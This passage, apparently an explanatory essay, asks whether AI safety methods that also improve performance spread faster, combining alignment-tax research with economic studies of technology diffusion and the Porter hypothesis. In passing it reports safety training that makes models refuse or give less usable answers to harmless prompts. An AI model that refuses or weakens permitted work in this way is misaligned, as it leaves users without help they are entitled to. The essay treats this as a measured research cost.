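# Do AI safety methods spread faster when they also improve performance?

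## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety methods are techniques that make an AI system less likely to cause harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering what it writes. Developers are mostly free to choose whether to use them. Some methods make a system slower or worse at its work, while others make it cheaper to run or better at its work. Whether developers adopt the second kind sooner and more widely is a question about how technology spreads, and economists have studied a similar question about pollution controls for decades.

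Suppose two safeguards stop the same harmful outputs equally well, but one adds 25% to the cost of running the model and the other adds almost nothing. In two years, companies will probably be using the cheaper one, since they would pay the extra 25% on every request and most of the people the safeguard protects are not their customers. But a regulator could require the more expensive one, or the cheaper one could need months of engineering that nobody schedules. Companies could also use neither, because low cost alone doesn't give them a reason to adopt a safeguard.

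A safeguard that also made the model faster would give adopters a reason to use it. It would be a bundled safety measure, which reduces harm to others and also gives its adopter a private gain, such as lower cost, a shorter wait for answers or better output. The adopter cares about the private net cost, which is the cost of adopting the measure minus any performance gain. It is negative when the gain exceeds the cost.

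### Who pays and who benefits

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, gives the example of a system that lets people make intimate images of others without their consent. A company weighing a safeguard against such images would bear the safeguard's full cost, but it bears the victims' losses only through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. It therefore spends less on safety than it would if it bore all the losses itself. The report adds that companies have the least incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival.

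The benefits of safety spending can also go to firms other than the one that pays. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled one provider selling access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. Accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the agencies money. Both the provider and the agencies can buy extra safety training data to make accidents rarer. The data the provider buys helps every agency, but the provider gets back only what it can bargain for in access fees.

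The shortfall can be large. If agencies pay by subscription and still do some safety training of their own, the provider's investment is the industry's best level multiplied by φ^(1/(1−ρ)), where φ is the provider's bargaining power and ρ measures how well its data transfers to the agencies' tasks. With both at one half, the provider invests about a quarter of the best amount. The agencies generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and takes business from its rivals. So competition does not always lead to too little investment in safety, and much depends on who gains from that investment. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, though, and assumes that extra safety data never makes the model less useful, which excludes the hardest cases.

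The Porter hypothesis, named after the economist Michael Porter, is the claim that well-designed environmental regulation prompts innovation that can offset the cost of complying. The resulting savings or product improvements, called innovation offsets, repay part or all of that cost. Economists have tested weaker and stronger versions of the claim. Porter argued that regulation can lead to private gains. The question here is whether such gains speed the adoption of AI safety methods, with or without regulation.

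### Measuring the safety tax

The safety tax, also called the alignment tax, is what a developer gives up by building a safer AI system instead of a less safe one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* points out that the word "tax" is slightly misleading, because it includes developer time, computation and performance as well as money. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version. The EA Forum credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses to a tax above zero: getting developers to accept it, or reducing it.

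Researchers usually measure the tax by subtraction, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*:

safety tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

The scores come from tests of general ability. A result below zero is a negative safety tax, meaning the system is more capable with the method than without it. Askell and colleagues (2021) already wrote of "taxes/bonuses" in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. When they gave models a prompt that set up a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, small models did significantly worse on their evaluations, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did noticeably better.

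The subtraction leaves out how much safety the developer gained for the loss. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering, once on each of two safety datasets, using 1,000 examples each time. DirectRefusal teaches a short fixed thought followed by a refusal, and SafeChain teaches longer reasoning. The paper then averaged the model's scores on three mathematics and science tests and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

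| Safety data | Average reasoning score | Safety tax | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.40 | – | 60.4% |
| SafeChain | 56.31 | 7.09 | 30.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 30.91 | 0.8% |

SafeChain's lower tax is misleading because the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful prompts. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) avoids this problem by defining the tax as the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed safety target. Two methods can then be compared only if they reach the same level of protection, as the two safeguards in the opening example do.

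The size of the tax also depends heavily on the training data. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), ordinary safety training cut a smaller model's average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, 21.1% or 40.7%, depending on the dataset. Refining the examples to be closer to the model's own writing style raised the 18.5% result to 48.7%, with safety about as good or better. Much of the lost accuracy therefore came from training on examples that matched the model's style poorly.

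Some definitions of the tax leave out performance gains. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, set the tax to zero whenever the score rises. This suits their aim of stopping safety training from damaging reasoning, but it hides the cases that matter most for adoption. Plain subtraction on their results, where a negative tax is a gain, gives an average tax of −1.45 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.68 at 7 billion and −0.49 at 14 billion. Differences that small may be noise, because one of the five tests is a mathematics contest with thirty problems, where a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. At 671 billion parameters, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.63 to 85.29. The tax seems close to zero rather than "eliminated".

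Ordinary tests also rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour, so Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, used harmless prompts that look dangerous. A judge model compared each answer with one from a copy of the same model whose refusal mechanism they had disabled. They measured the loss of helpfulness as the share of cases in which the judge found the copy more helpful. Qwen3 showed a small loss in some languages other than English, but only because its safety training was barely active in them. On two of the three prompt sets, refusals explained little of the loss. The safety-trained models answered, but with less usable detail. From the wider literature, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) sensibly concludes that safety and usefulness should be measured together, without assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

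### Leike's three taxes

Test scores don't measure what alignment costs a company. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, tried to get closer to that cost in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is any loss in performance compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computation and pay for the people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one aligned enough to release.

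Leike proposed measuring the performance tax as the extra computation the aligned model needs, at the time of use, to match the unaligned one. The tax is 100% if the model must always write two answers and keep the better one, and 30% if it must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks. (Leike's post gives 40% for the second case, which counts the answer the model would have written anyway.) The expensive safeguard in the opening example has a performance tax of 25%. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API can switch suppliers easily.

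His figures for the other two taxes are rough and date from 2022. He guessed that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, its base model, and thought most of that cost did not depend on the model's size. The alignment work took about nine months for GPT-3, but would have taken about three by the time he wrote because OpenAI could reuse code and data. A developer can spread a development tax over all later requests, while a performance tax applies to each one. A safeguard that is nearly free to run can still be slow and expensive to build, which may matter more to a company in a hurry.

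Leike cited image generators as evidence that performance taxes hold back adoption. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with conservative restrictions that interfered with some legitimate uses, and its less restricted competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, attracted more users. He noted that this is only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways.

A safety tax can vary across systems and tasks. In *Safety tax functions* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt lets it vary with how capable the technology has become. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026) proposes reserving expensive, very safe agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If tasks otherwise cost the same, making 1% of them ten times as expensive raises the total cost by only 9%. The proposal works only if someone can identify the dangerous tasks beforehand, which is itself a safety problem.

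### Four kinds of bundle

Safety and private gain can come together in at least four ways:

- The same mechanism yields both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, and people can reward harmlessness and usefulness in the same ratings. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that it made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did.
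- The safety measure saves an input. A brick kiln that burns its coal more completely puts out less soot and needs less coal for each brick.
- Safety permits a use that was otherwise barred. Amazon's safety framework, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises it, rules out public deployment of a model that crosses certain danger thresholds unless appropriate safeguards are in place. The safeguard then earns whatever the release earns.
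- A developer packages the safety measure with an unrelated improvement. A new version of a model might refuse more dangerous requests and, thanks to separate training, write better code. Customers who upgrade for the code get the refusals as well.

In practice, these cases differ in how easily an adopter can keep the performance gain and drop the safety. A kiln owner who saves coal also cuts soot. A developer can quite easily ship the better code without the refusals, so wide use of a version that packages them together is poor evidence that anyone wanted the safety part. When safety is a condition of release, whether a developer can drop it depends on who enforces the condition, and Amazon set its own.

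Shared mechanisms are harder to judge. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, represents safety and capability as directions in the space of a model's internal activations. A developer can move along one direction without moving along the other if the two are at right angles, but if they partly coincide, work on capability also improves safety somewhat, which is the condition for a negative tax. Young's "tax rate" is the squared overlap between the two directions, so it is the same whether they agree or oppose each other. This approach assumes that models store such properties as straight directions, a simplification with some experimental support.

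### What "spreads faster" can mean

Diffusion is the spread of a technique among its potential users over time. "Faster" diffusion can mean that the technique is first used earlier, that it spreads more quickly after first use, or that it eventually reaches a larger share of potential users. Economists measure the speed of spread after first use with the hazard rate, the chance that a potential user who has not yet adopted the technique will do so in the next period.

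The date of first use, the speed of spread and the final share can point in opposite directions. In a hypothetical group of a hundred companies, ten adopt safeguard A in 2027 and ten more each year until it stalls at forty. No company adopts safeguard B until 2029, when thirty do, and thirty more follow in each of the next two years. At the end of 2028, A leads by twenty companies to none. A year later they are level at thirty, and by the end of 2031 B leads by ninety to forty. A started earlier, but B spread faster and further. A question about what companies will be using "in two years" therefore mixes the date of first use with the speed of spread, and its answer reveals very little about the final share.

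No study appears to have directly tested whether AI safety methods that improve performance do better on any of the three counts. A test would need dated records of which developers adopted which methods and what each method cost them, but companies publish little about either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists how to encourage or enforce the adoption of safeguards as an evidence gap. Better records exist for older technologies, some of which have had decades to spread.

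## How private costs and gains set the pace of adoption

One of the best-documented older technologies is hybrid corn. American farmers began planting it on a commercial scale in the early 1930s, and it yielded about 15 to 20% more per acre than the open-pollinated varieties they had used before. Yet Iowa took it up years before Alabama did. The economist Zvi Griliches set out to explain the difference in *Hybrid Corn* (1957). To each area's records he fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

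P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

P(t) is the share of corn land planted with hybrids in year t. K is the ceiling, where the curve levels off, and b is the slope, which measures how quickly hybrids spread. The constant a only sets the curve's position in time. Griliches defined an area's origin as the year it reached 10%. The three meanings of "faster" are therefore an earlier origin, a steeper slope and a higher ceiling.

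For hybrid corn, an early start, fast adoption and a high ceiling mostly went together. Parts of Iowa reached 10% adoption in 1936, while parts of Alabama did so only after 1948, as Griliches reported in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960). Adoption in Iowa was also among the fastest. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but had levelled off at 30 to 60% in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where yields were low and erratic.

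Profit explains much of this. The percentage gain was about the same everywhere, so the gain in bushels was largest on land that already yielded well. A 20% improvement adds ten bushels to an acre that yields fifty, but only four to an acre that yields twenty. Farmers switched faster and eventually switched more of their land where they gained more per acre and grew more acres of corn.

When adoption began in each area depended on suppliers, because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality. Seed companies started where the market was densest and entry was cheapest. Public research could change this order. Experiment stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin began early and contributed more than the importance of corn in their states would suggest, which helped hybrids spread north faster than south. An AI safety method also has to exist before anyone can adopt it, and its developers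 may have quite different reasons from its users.

### Who adopts at a given cost

Griliches's curves describe whole areas. For a single user's decision, the simplest model is a threshold. A user adopts a safeguard when

v + p + b ≥ c

Here v is the private value the user puts on safety itself, p is the penalty the user expects to avoid by adopting, b is the performance gain, and c is the cost. All four can be expressed as percentages of the system's running cost. Rearranging gives v ≥ c − b − p, so a user adopts if they value safety at least as much as the private net cost (c − b) minus the penalty they expect to avoid.

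Users differ in how much they value safety. If F(x) is the share of users whose v is below x, then

share adopting = 1 − F(c − b − p)

Suppose, for example, that v follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 2% of running cost and a standard deviation of 4%, and that there is no penalty.

| Private net cost | Share adopting |
|---|---|
| 23.7% | about 0% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 5% | 23% |
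| 0.5% | 65% |
| −5% | 96% |

Adoption rises smoothly as a safeguard's net cost falls past zero. Cutting the net cost from 1.5% to 0.5% raises adoption from 55% to 65%, and cutting it by another percentage point, to −0.5%, raises adoption to 73%. At a net cost of zero, 31% of users still decline because their v, drawn from the bell curve, is negative. A company that earns money from the outputs the safeguard blocks would be one of them.

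The effect of reducing a safeguard's net cost depends on how many users would accept the new cost but not the old one. Cutting it from 23.7% to 10% is a large engineering achievement but wins over only 2% of users, because few value safety enough to accept a 10% cost. Cutting it from 5% to 0.5% is a third as large a reduction and wins over 42%. A research project may therefore have no visible effect on adoption, even if it achieves half the reduction needed for widespread use.

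The result changes if users are all alike. If everyone placed no value on safety, everyone would adopt at a negative net cost and nobody would at a positive one. If the value users place on safety has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5%, adoption is 2% at a net cost of 1% and 98% at −1%. So the claim that a safety method must pay for itself to spread assumes an F in which nearly all users place almost no value on safety. In *Technology diffusion* (2021), Stokey describes a model of farm machinery with the same feature. Either every farmer uses the modern method or none does, unless adoption has a fixed cost, in which case only farmers above a certain level of ability use it.

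In the model, an expected penalty for going without a safeguard raises adoption as much as an equal performance gain. If the safeguard costs 10%, either an expected fine of 5% or a performance gain of 5% raises adoption from 2% to 23%. But the model assumes that users take the gains on offer, which they often do not, and that they ignore their rivals' choices, which are central to models of technology races.

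A threshold explains the adoption of the mechanical reaper well. A reaper saved labour on every acre harvested but cost the same whatever the farm's size, so buying one paid only above a certain acreage. Inventors patented reapers in 1833 and 1834, but American farmers didn't buy them in large numbers until the mid-1850s. As Rhodes (2016) recounts in *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*, the economist Paul David argued in the 1960s that most farms had been too small. *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah* puts David's threshold at 46 acres of wheat at the start of the 1850s. The average farm was about 21 acres short of it in 1849–53 but only five acres short over the next four years, because farms had grown and rising wages had lowered the threshold.

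Other historians have found problems with this account. Alan Olmstead pointed out that farmers shared reapers. In a sample of purchases from the McCormick company in the 1850s, a quarter had joint buyers. *Beyond the Threshold* (Olmstead and Rhode, 1995) found surprisingly many small farmers among the early buyers and concluded that local markets for reaping services had sped up adoption. Olmstead also objected that David treated the reaper of the 1830s as a finished machine. *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario* (Pomfret, 1976) added the distribution of farm sizes to David's model and reproduced the S-curve, but found that better reaper design mattered more than larger farms or changes in wages and prices.

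These objections only slightly weaken the general idea of a threshold. They show that the relevant cost is that of access, which changes over time and may be well below the cost of ownership. A small company that could never build a safeguard may be able to rent one from its model provider.

### How fast they adopt

The threshold model gives the share of users for whom adoption is worthwhile, but not how long they take. Economists often study timing with a proportional hazard model:

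h(t) = h₀(t) exp(X′β)

Here h(t) is the hazard rate, and the baseline h₀(t) is common to all users. X lists the circumstances that differ between users, such as net cost or company size, and β gives the weight of each. Because of the exponential, their effects multiply the baseline instead of adding to it.

In another invented example, safeguard A has a net cost of 5% and safeguard B has a net cost of zero. The baseline hazard is 5% a year, X is the number of percentage points by which the net cost falls below 5%, and β is 0.14. A's hazard is then 5% a year and B's is 5% × exp(0.14 × 5), or about 10%. After one year, 5% of users have adopted A and 10% have adopted B. After ten years the shares are 40% and 65%, and after thirty they are 79% and 96%. B's hazard is about twice A's throughout, but the gap in adoption grows from 5 points to 25 and then shrinks to 17. Two researchers who compared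 adoption at different dates could therefore disagree about how much the cost mattered.

Real hazards can be much lower than that. Snyder, Miller and Stavins (2003), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation On Technology Diffusion*, estimated a hazard of 1.28% a year for an average American chlorine plant switching to a cleaner process. At that rate, only about 12% of plants would switch in a decade.

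With a constant hazard, more users adopt in the first year than in any later one, so the curve has no slow start. The curve is S-shaped only if the hazard rises over time, which falling costs or imitation can cause. The survey *Models of Technology Diffusion* contrasts epidemic and probit models. In epidemic models, a lack of information about the technology and how to use it limits its spread. In probit models, which include the threshold model above, firms adopt at different times because their goals and abilities differ.

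The logistic curve fits the epidemic story because, when the ceiling is 100%, the hazard at any moment equals the slope b times the share who have already adopted. With a slope of 1, the hazard is 10% a year when a tenth of users have adopted and 50% a year when half have. But falling costs can produce a similar curve, so you can't tell from an S-shape alone whether people were copying each other or waiting for a lower price. Griliches was later "not entirely happy" with his formulation, in which adoption simply rises with time. He had also tried a version in which the rate depended directly on profit.

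Profit and information are linked because a large gain is easier to notice. Harvests vary from year to year, so a farmer needs fewer of them to detect a big difference than a small one. Griliches found that almost no farmers planted hybrids on all their corn land the first time. Most tested them on a small part of it. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the standard work on the subject, the sociologist Everett Rogers listed an innovation's advantage over what it replaces, the ease of trying it, and the visibility of its results among the qualities that speed its spread.

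In theory, safety measures that also improve performance have a second advantage, because companies can see the performance gain more easily than the safety benefit. A company can measure a shorter wait for answers in an afternoon, but may never observe the rare accident that a safeguard prevented. The performance gain would then speed adoption by more than its size suggests.

The size of the initial investment also affects how fast a technology spreads. Stokey reviews a 1961 study by Edwin Mansfield of twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railroads. It took between 0.9 and 15 years for half of the large firms in an industry to adopt an innovation, with an average of 7.8 years. More profitable innovations spread faster, while those that needed a larger initial investment relative to the firms' assets spread more slowly. The sample is small, and one outlier affected the size of the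 estimates, though not their direction. If the pattern holds for AI, a safeguard with no running cost could still spread slowly because of what Leike called the development tax.

Diesel locomotives show that private gains don't guarantee fast adoption. From the start they used fuel more efficiently than steam engines, ran faster and needed less maintenance. American railroads first used them in 1925, but by 1945 only about 10% of locomotives were diesel, compared with almost 90% in 1955. Stokey suggests that the Depression and the war discouraged large investments and that rising wages later favoured diesel, but calls the slow start a puzzle and notes that testing this explanation would take more data on costs.

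### When a private gain comes with a public benefit

The threshold model includes only the benefit to the user. To include the benefit to others, economists use the theory of impure public goods, which Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler set out in the 1980s and 1990s. An impure public good gives its buyer a private benefit and everyone a shared one. In *Impure Public Goods and the Comparative Statics of Environmentally Friendly Consumption* (2003), Kotchen applied the theory to products such as shade-grown coffee. Farmers grow it under the forest canopy instead of on cleared land, so the buyer gets coffee and migratory birds keep a refuge.

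In the model, people care about the benefits, not about the goods as such. Each unit of the green good yields α units of a private benefit X and β units of a public benefit Y. Someone who buys g units therefore enjoys

X = αg and Y = βg + Ỹ

where Ỹ is the amount of the public benefit that everyone else provides. Whether a cheaper green good leads to more of the public benefit depends on what else people can buy.

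When ordinary coffee is the only alternative, the extra that a buyer pays for shade-grown coffee is in effect the price of protecting forest. Suppose, using invented prices, that ordinary coffee costs $10 a bag and shade-grown coffee costs $12, tastes the same and protects two square metres of forest. The buyer then pays $1 per square metre. Cutting the price of shade-grown coffee to $11 halves that to 50 cents, and the buyer protects more forest. In Kotchen's model, a lower price always has this effect when the conventional product is the alternative and donations aren't possible.

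Donations can reverse the result. In Kotchen's example, people can buy nuts from sustainably managed rainforest, which have no close conventional substitute, and can also donate directly to protect the forest. Someone might buy ten bags of nuts, each protecting one square metre, and donate enough to protect another twenty. If the nuts become cheaper, she might buy fifteen bags but donate only enough to protect twelve square metres, so the total area she protects falls from 30 to 27 square metres. This can happen only if nuts and forest protection are substitutes for her, meaning that when nuts get cheaper she wants more nuts and less protection. If they were complements, cheaper nuts would lead her to protect more forest. Improving the product can also reduce the total, even if the improvement is that each bag protects more forest.

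Kotchen (2006), in *Green Markets and Private Provision of Public Goods*, showed that under reasonable conditions, markets for green goods can help or harm the environment and social welfare. An earlier version of the paper derived conditions that rule out the harm. According to *When Green Markets Backfire*, which summarises research by Fabian Herweg, Botond Kőszegi and Klaus Schmidt, separating green goods from ordinary ones reduces harm only if demand from environmentally motivated buyers is large relative to the green supply. Otherwise, those buyers may buy green goods that someone else would have bought anyway.

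A company choosing between a bundled AI safeguard and no safeguard is roughly like the coffee buyer, and a cheaper bundle can only help. A company that already pays for separate safety testing is closer to the nut buyer, and might cut its testing budget once its model comes with some safety built in. The analogy is loose, since Kotchen's buyers care about the forest itself and a company may care mainly about its reputation. Still, if companies do cut testing, counting adopters of a bundled method can overstate how much safety the method added.

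Bundling a public benefit with a private one can also limit how much people cut their contributions when others contribute more. In Kotchen's model, people who can donate or switch to the ordinary product cut their own contributions by exactly as much as others add, assuming that extra income doesn't change how much of the public benefit they want. When the bundle is the only source of both benefits, people can't contribute less without giving up some of the private benefit too, so a kiln owner whose neighbours all clean up their smoke still has a reason to burn less coal. In that case, people offset only part of what others add if the two benefits are substitutes.

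### Did the private gain cause the adoption?

Under the threshold model, we would expect most widely used AI safety methods to also improve performance. But the same pattern could appear even if performance gains had no effect on adoption.

People remember the safety methods that spread and forget the rest, which can make performance gains seem to matter more than they do. If researchers propose 100 methods, 75 of which improve performance, and a fifth of each kind spreads, then 15 of the 20 methods that spread will improve performance. Anyone who looked only at those 20 would credit the performance gains, although they made no difference to a method's chances. Avoiding this mistake requires counting the methods that failed to spread too, but companies rarely announce that they have dropped a safeguard.

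Success also changes how people remember a technology's early years. According to Rhodes, the McCormick family sold only one reaper in the 1830s and had to take it back from a dissatisfied customer. The company later advertised that Cyrus McCormick's machine had worked well in 1831, and Olmstead complained that people had come to accept the idea of a reaper "born fully developed" as historical fact. Someone who believed it would conclude that farmers had ignored an obviously profitable machine for twenty years.

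Wide adoption can also lower a method's cost, because popular methods attract engineers who make them cheaper. Stokey treats this as a normal part of diffusion, in which a technology's quality typically improves and the cost of adopting it falls as more people use it. Leike's estimate that OpenAI's alignment work took less time as it progressed fits this pattern. If costs are measured today, a widely used safeguard will look cheap beside one that nobody has worked on since its first paper. A fair comparison would use the cost at the time each company decided whether to adopt the method.

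Regulation can drive both adoption and cost-cutting. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, in *Technology Policy for Energy and the Environment*, conclude from theory and evidence that both regulatory and market incentives influence the rate and direction of technological advance. Kerr and Newell (2003), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, studied American oil refineries from 1971 to 1995, while the government was phasing lead out of petrol. They found that the refineries' adoption of new technology was consistent with a response to market incentives, plant characteristics and the policies in force, so a study of costs alone would have missed part of the explanation.

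The invented users in the threshold example show how misleading this can be. Suppose a safeguard adds 10% to running costs, and 2% of users adopt it. The government then fines non-adopters 8% of running costs, and adoption rises to 50%. Suppliers respond to the new demand by cutting the safeguard's cost to 6%, and adoption reaches 84%. An observer who tracked only costs and adoption would see adoption rise 82 points as the cost fell four points. Without the fine, the same cost cut would have raised adoption to only 16%.

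Griliches's study of corn avoids much of this trouble. He compared areas that all had access to the same kind of technology, so forgotten failures matter less. His measures of profitability included yields from before hybrids arrived, which the popularity of hybrids could not have changed. An equivalent study of AI would follow one safeguard across companies whose costs of using it differed for reasons that predate it. Some doubt would remain, as it did for Griliches. He admitted that in the United States poor corn land and poor farmers were mostly found in the same places, so it was hard to tell whether low profits or poverty had slowed adoption. His best evidence that low profits slowed it came from the western edge of the Corn Belt, where hybrids spread slowly because corn grew poorly, even though farmers there weren't especially poor.

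## Whether environmental regulation makes firms more productive

American farmers planted hybrid corn without a law requiring it because it yielded more. Michael Porter, an economist at Harvard Business School, argued in 1991 that companies often need a law before they will make profitable changes. He wrote that strict environmental rules do not inevitably put a country's firms at a disadvantage against foreign rivals, and "often enhance" their position. Until then, virtually all economists had held the opposite view, according to *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011). They reasoned that a rule against pollution narrows a firm's choices, and that a firm that could profit by cutting pollution would already have done so. The review's 2013 version says the idea that pollution controls can spur businesses to reduce waste dates back to the 1800s, but credits Porter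 with bringing it into mainstream debate.

### Porter's argument and his cases

Porter and van der Linde set out the full argument in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995). They see pollution as a sign of waste because it often consists of materials or energy that a firm bought but didn't turn into something it could sell. Firms overlook this waste because managers have limited attention and poor information. One large chemicals producer thought it had 40 waste streams until an audit found 497.

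Porter and van der Linde argue that a rule can help firms in several ways. It draws managers' attention to a neglected part of the business, and if they have to measure their emissions, they learn where the waste is. It makes the return on cleaner equipment more certain, and it puts pressure on organisations that would rather not change. It also stops rivals from gaining an edge by putting off the investment while the new technology is still expensive. Porter and van der Linde accept that the savings will sometimes fall short of the costs, and they think rules are necessary in those cases too.

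They also argue that a stricter rule can cost a firm less, because the innovation offsets may rise faster than the cost of the changes. Suppose a factory meets a lax rule by spending $1 million on an end-of-pipe filter that saves no money. A stricter rule that no filter could meet might force the factory to redesign its process for $3 million, but the new process could save $2.5 million in materials. The net cost would then be $500,000 instead of $1 million.

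Environmental regulation can make a factory more productive only if the factory is free to redesign its process. Porter and van der Linde therefore wanted regulators to set goals and leave the method to industry, reward continued improvement, and minimize uncertainty. They thought American rules had often done the opposite by naming a "best available technology", which gave firms little reason to look for a better one.

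Most of their evidence comes from individual companies. Raytheon, an electronics manufacturer, had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists initially thought this impossible, but they found a reusable cleaning agent that improved average product quality and lowered operating costs. Four other cases come with figures:

| Company | Change | Cost | Reported saving |
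|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Chemical | Redesigned a gas-cleaning process after having to close its evaporation ponds | $250,000 | $2.4 million a year |
| Robbins (jewellery) | Purified and reused its plating water | $220,000 | Over $115,000 a year |
| 3M | Coated tablets with a water-based liquid instead of a solvent | $60,000 | $15,000 a year, plus $180,000 of pollution equipment it no longer needed |
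| Ciba-Geigy (dyes) | Changed two steps in production | Not given | $740,000 a year |

Some of these savings exist only because of regulation. Without it, 3M would not have needed the $180,000 of pollution equipment, so avoiding that purchase made compliance cheaper but did not leave the company better off than it would have been with no rule. Compared with no rule, 3M spent $60,000 to save $15,000 a year, which takes four years to pay back. Robbins recovered its money in about two years and Dow in less than six weeks, although part of what they saved was the cost of handling waste, which regulation can raise. Dow's project is the hardest to explain if firms already take every profitable opportunity.

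Porter and van der Linde also cite a survey of 29 chemical plants by INFORM, an environmental research organisation. Of 181 changes that reduced waste at its source, only one raised net costs. Nearly two-thirds of the 38 changes with payback data repaid the investment within six months. But the plants had chosen to make these changes, and managers would have rejected many unprofitable ones beforehand. The plants also cited waste disposal costs more often than environmental regulation as a motive, which suggests that private savings were a major reason for the changes.

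### The case against

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) replied in the same issue with *Tightening Environmental Standards*. They argued from economic theory and cost data that offsets are special cases and "minuscule relative to control costs", so the benefits of a cleaner environment have to justify the cost of environmental programmes.

According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, Palmer and her co-authors reported that the United States spent $102 billion on controlling pollution in 1992, while the estimated offsets came to less than $2 billion. They also contacted Dow and three other companies that Porter and van der Linde had praised. Officials at each said that environmental protection was a significant net cost, despite savings in some instances.

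They attributed the success stories to the number of firms regulated. Hundreds of thousands of American firms were subject to environmental rules, so it would have been hard not to find some that had gained. If one in a thousand gained, 200,000 firms would provide 200 examples. Porter and van der Linde conceded in a footnote that no number of examples proves that firms can always offset the cost of regulation through innovation.

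Industry forecasts of the cost of complying with regulation tend to be too high, partly because the firms that supply them oppose the rule and partly because the forecasts assume no innovation. In one study of pulp and paper, compliance cost between $4.00 and $5.50 per ton, while the industry had forecast $16.40. Analysts expected permits to emit sulphur dioxide to trade at $300 to $600 a ton or more in the programme's first phase, but they sold for $170 to $250. Innovation may have made compliance much cheaper than expected in both cases, but firms still paid something, so neither case shows that regulation raised profits.

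Porter and van der Linde also objected that cost surveys record filters and treatment plants but miss the gains from a redesigned process. That is probably true, since company accounts have no obvious line for such gains. But offsets could have matched costs in 1992 only if the official estimate missed about 98% of the offsets.

The two sides were partly arguing about different rules. Palmer and her co-authors counted the costs of existing regulation, whereas Porter and van der Linde made their claim about well-designed regulation and thought existing regulation was bad. The 1992 totals therefore can't refute that claim, but they do weaken the case for expecting gains from an ordinary rule. The claim is also difficult to test, because few governments have written the kind of rules it covers.

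### Why a firm might pass up a profit

Economists later tried to explain how an environmental rule could raise profits without simply assuming that firms are careless. Ambec and colleagues group the explanations by whether the problem lies inside the firm or in the market.

The manager who makes a firm's decisions may not want what its owners want. A manager may be averse to risk, or may put off projects whose costs come now and whose benefits come later. Suppose a cleaner process would take effort worth $10,000 this year and return $12,000 next year, but the manager values next year's money at 70% of its amount. The project then looks like a loss of $1,600, so the manager postpones it. It will look just as unattractive a year later, so the delay will continue unless a legal deadline ends it.

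The head of a division can also be the only person in the firm who knows what a cleaner technology costs, so he can exaggerate the figure and keep the difference in his budget. In a model by Stefan Ambec and Philippe Barla, regulation reduces how much he can keep this way. The firm profits from the regulation if this saves it more than it pays to comply.

Markets can have problems even when every firm is well run. Firms can copy some of each other's research, so a firm that pays for research gets only part of the return. For example, two rivals might each be able to spend $10 million developing a cleaner and cheaper process. The work would be worth $8 million to the firm that did it and $5 million to the other, which could copy some of it.

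| | Rival invests | Rival does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Firm invests | +$3 million | −$2 million |
| Firm does not invest | +$5 million | 0 |

Each firm earns $2 million more by not investing, whatever its rival does. So neither invests, although a rule requiring both to invest would make each $3 million better off.

These theories show that the Porter hypothesis is possible, but they don't make it likely in any given industry. A regulator who wanted more research could subsidise it directly, and a pollution rule will correct a shortage of research only by luck. David Popp reconciles the evidence from companies with the national totals by pointing out that the returns to research are very uneven, so a few projects can save a firm far more than it spends on compliance even if the average project does not.

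The argument also bears on bundled safety measures. If Palmer and her co-authors are right, firms adopt most profitable measures without any rule, so a performance gain is a strong reason to expect adoption. If Porter and van der Linde are right, firms leave many such measures unused until someone forces them to look. Porter and van der Linde say that Raytheon would not have adopted its better cleaning agent without the ban. In the threshold model, a firm can fail to adopt a measure even when the benefit b exceeds the cost c, because nobody there has noticed b. The more often this happens, the less a developer of safety methods can rely on performance gains alone.

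### Three versions of the hypothesis

Before anyone could test Porter's claim, someone had to say exactly what it was. In 1997 Jaffe and Palmer, in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, separated three versions:

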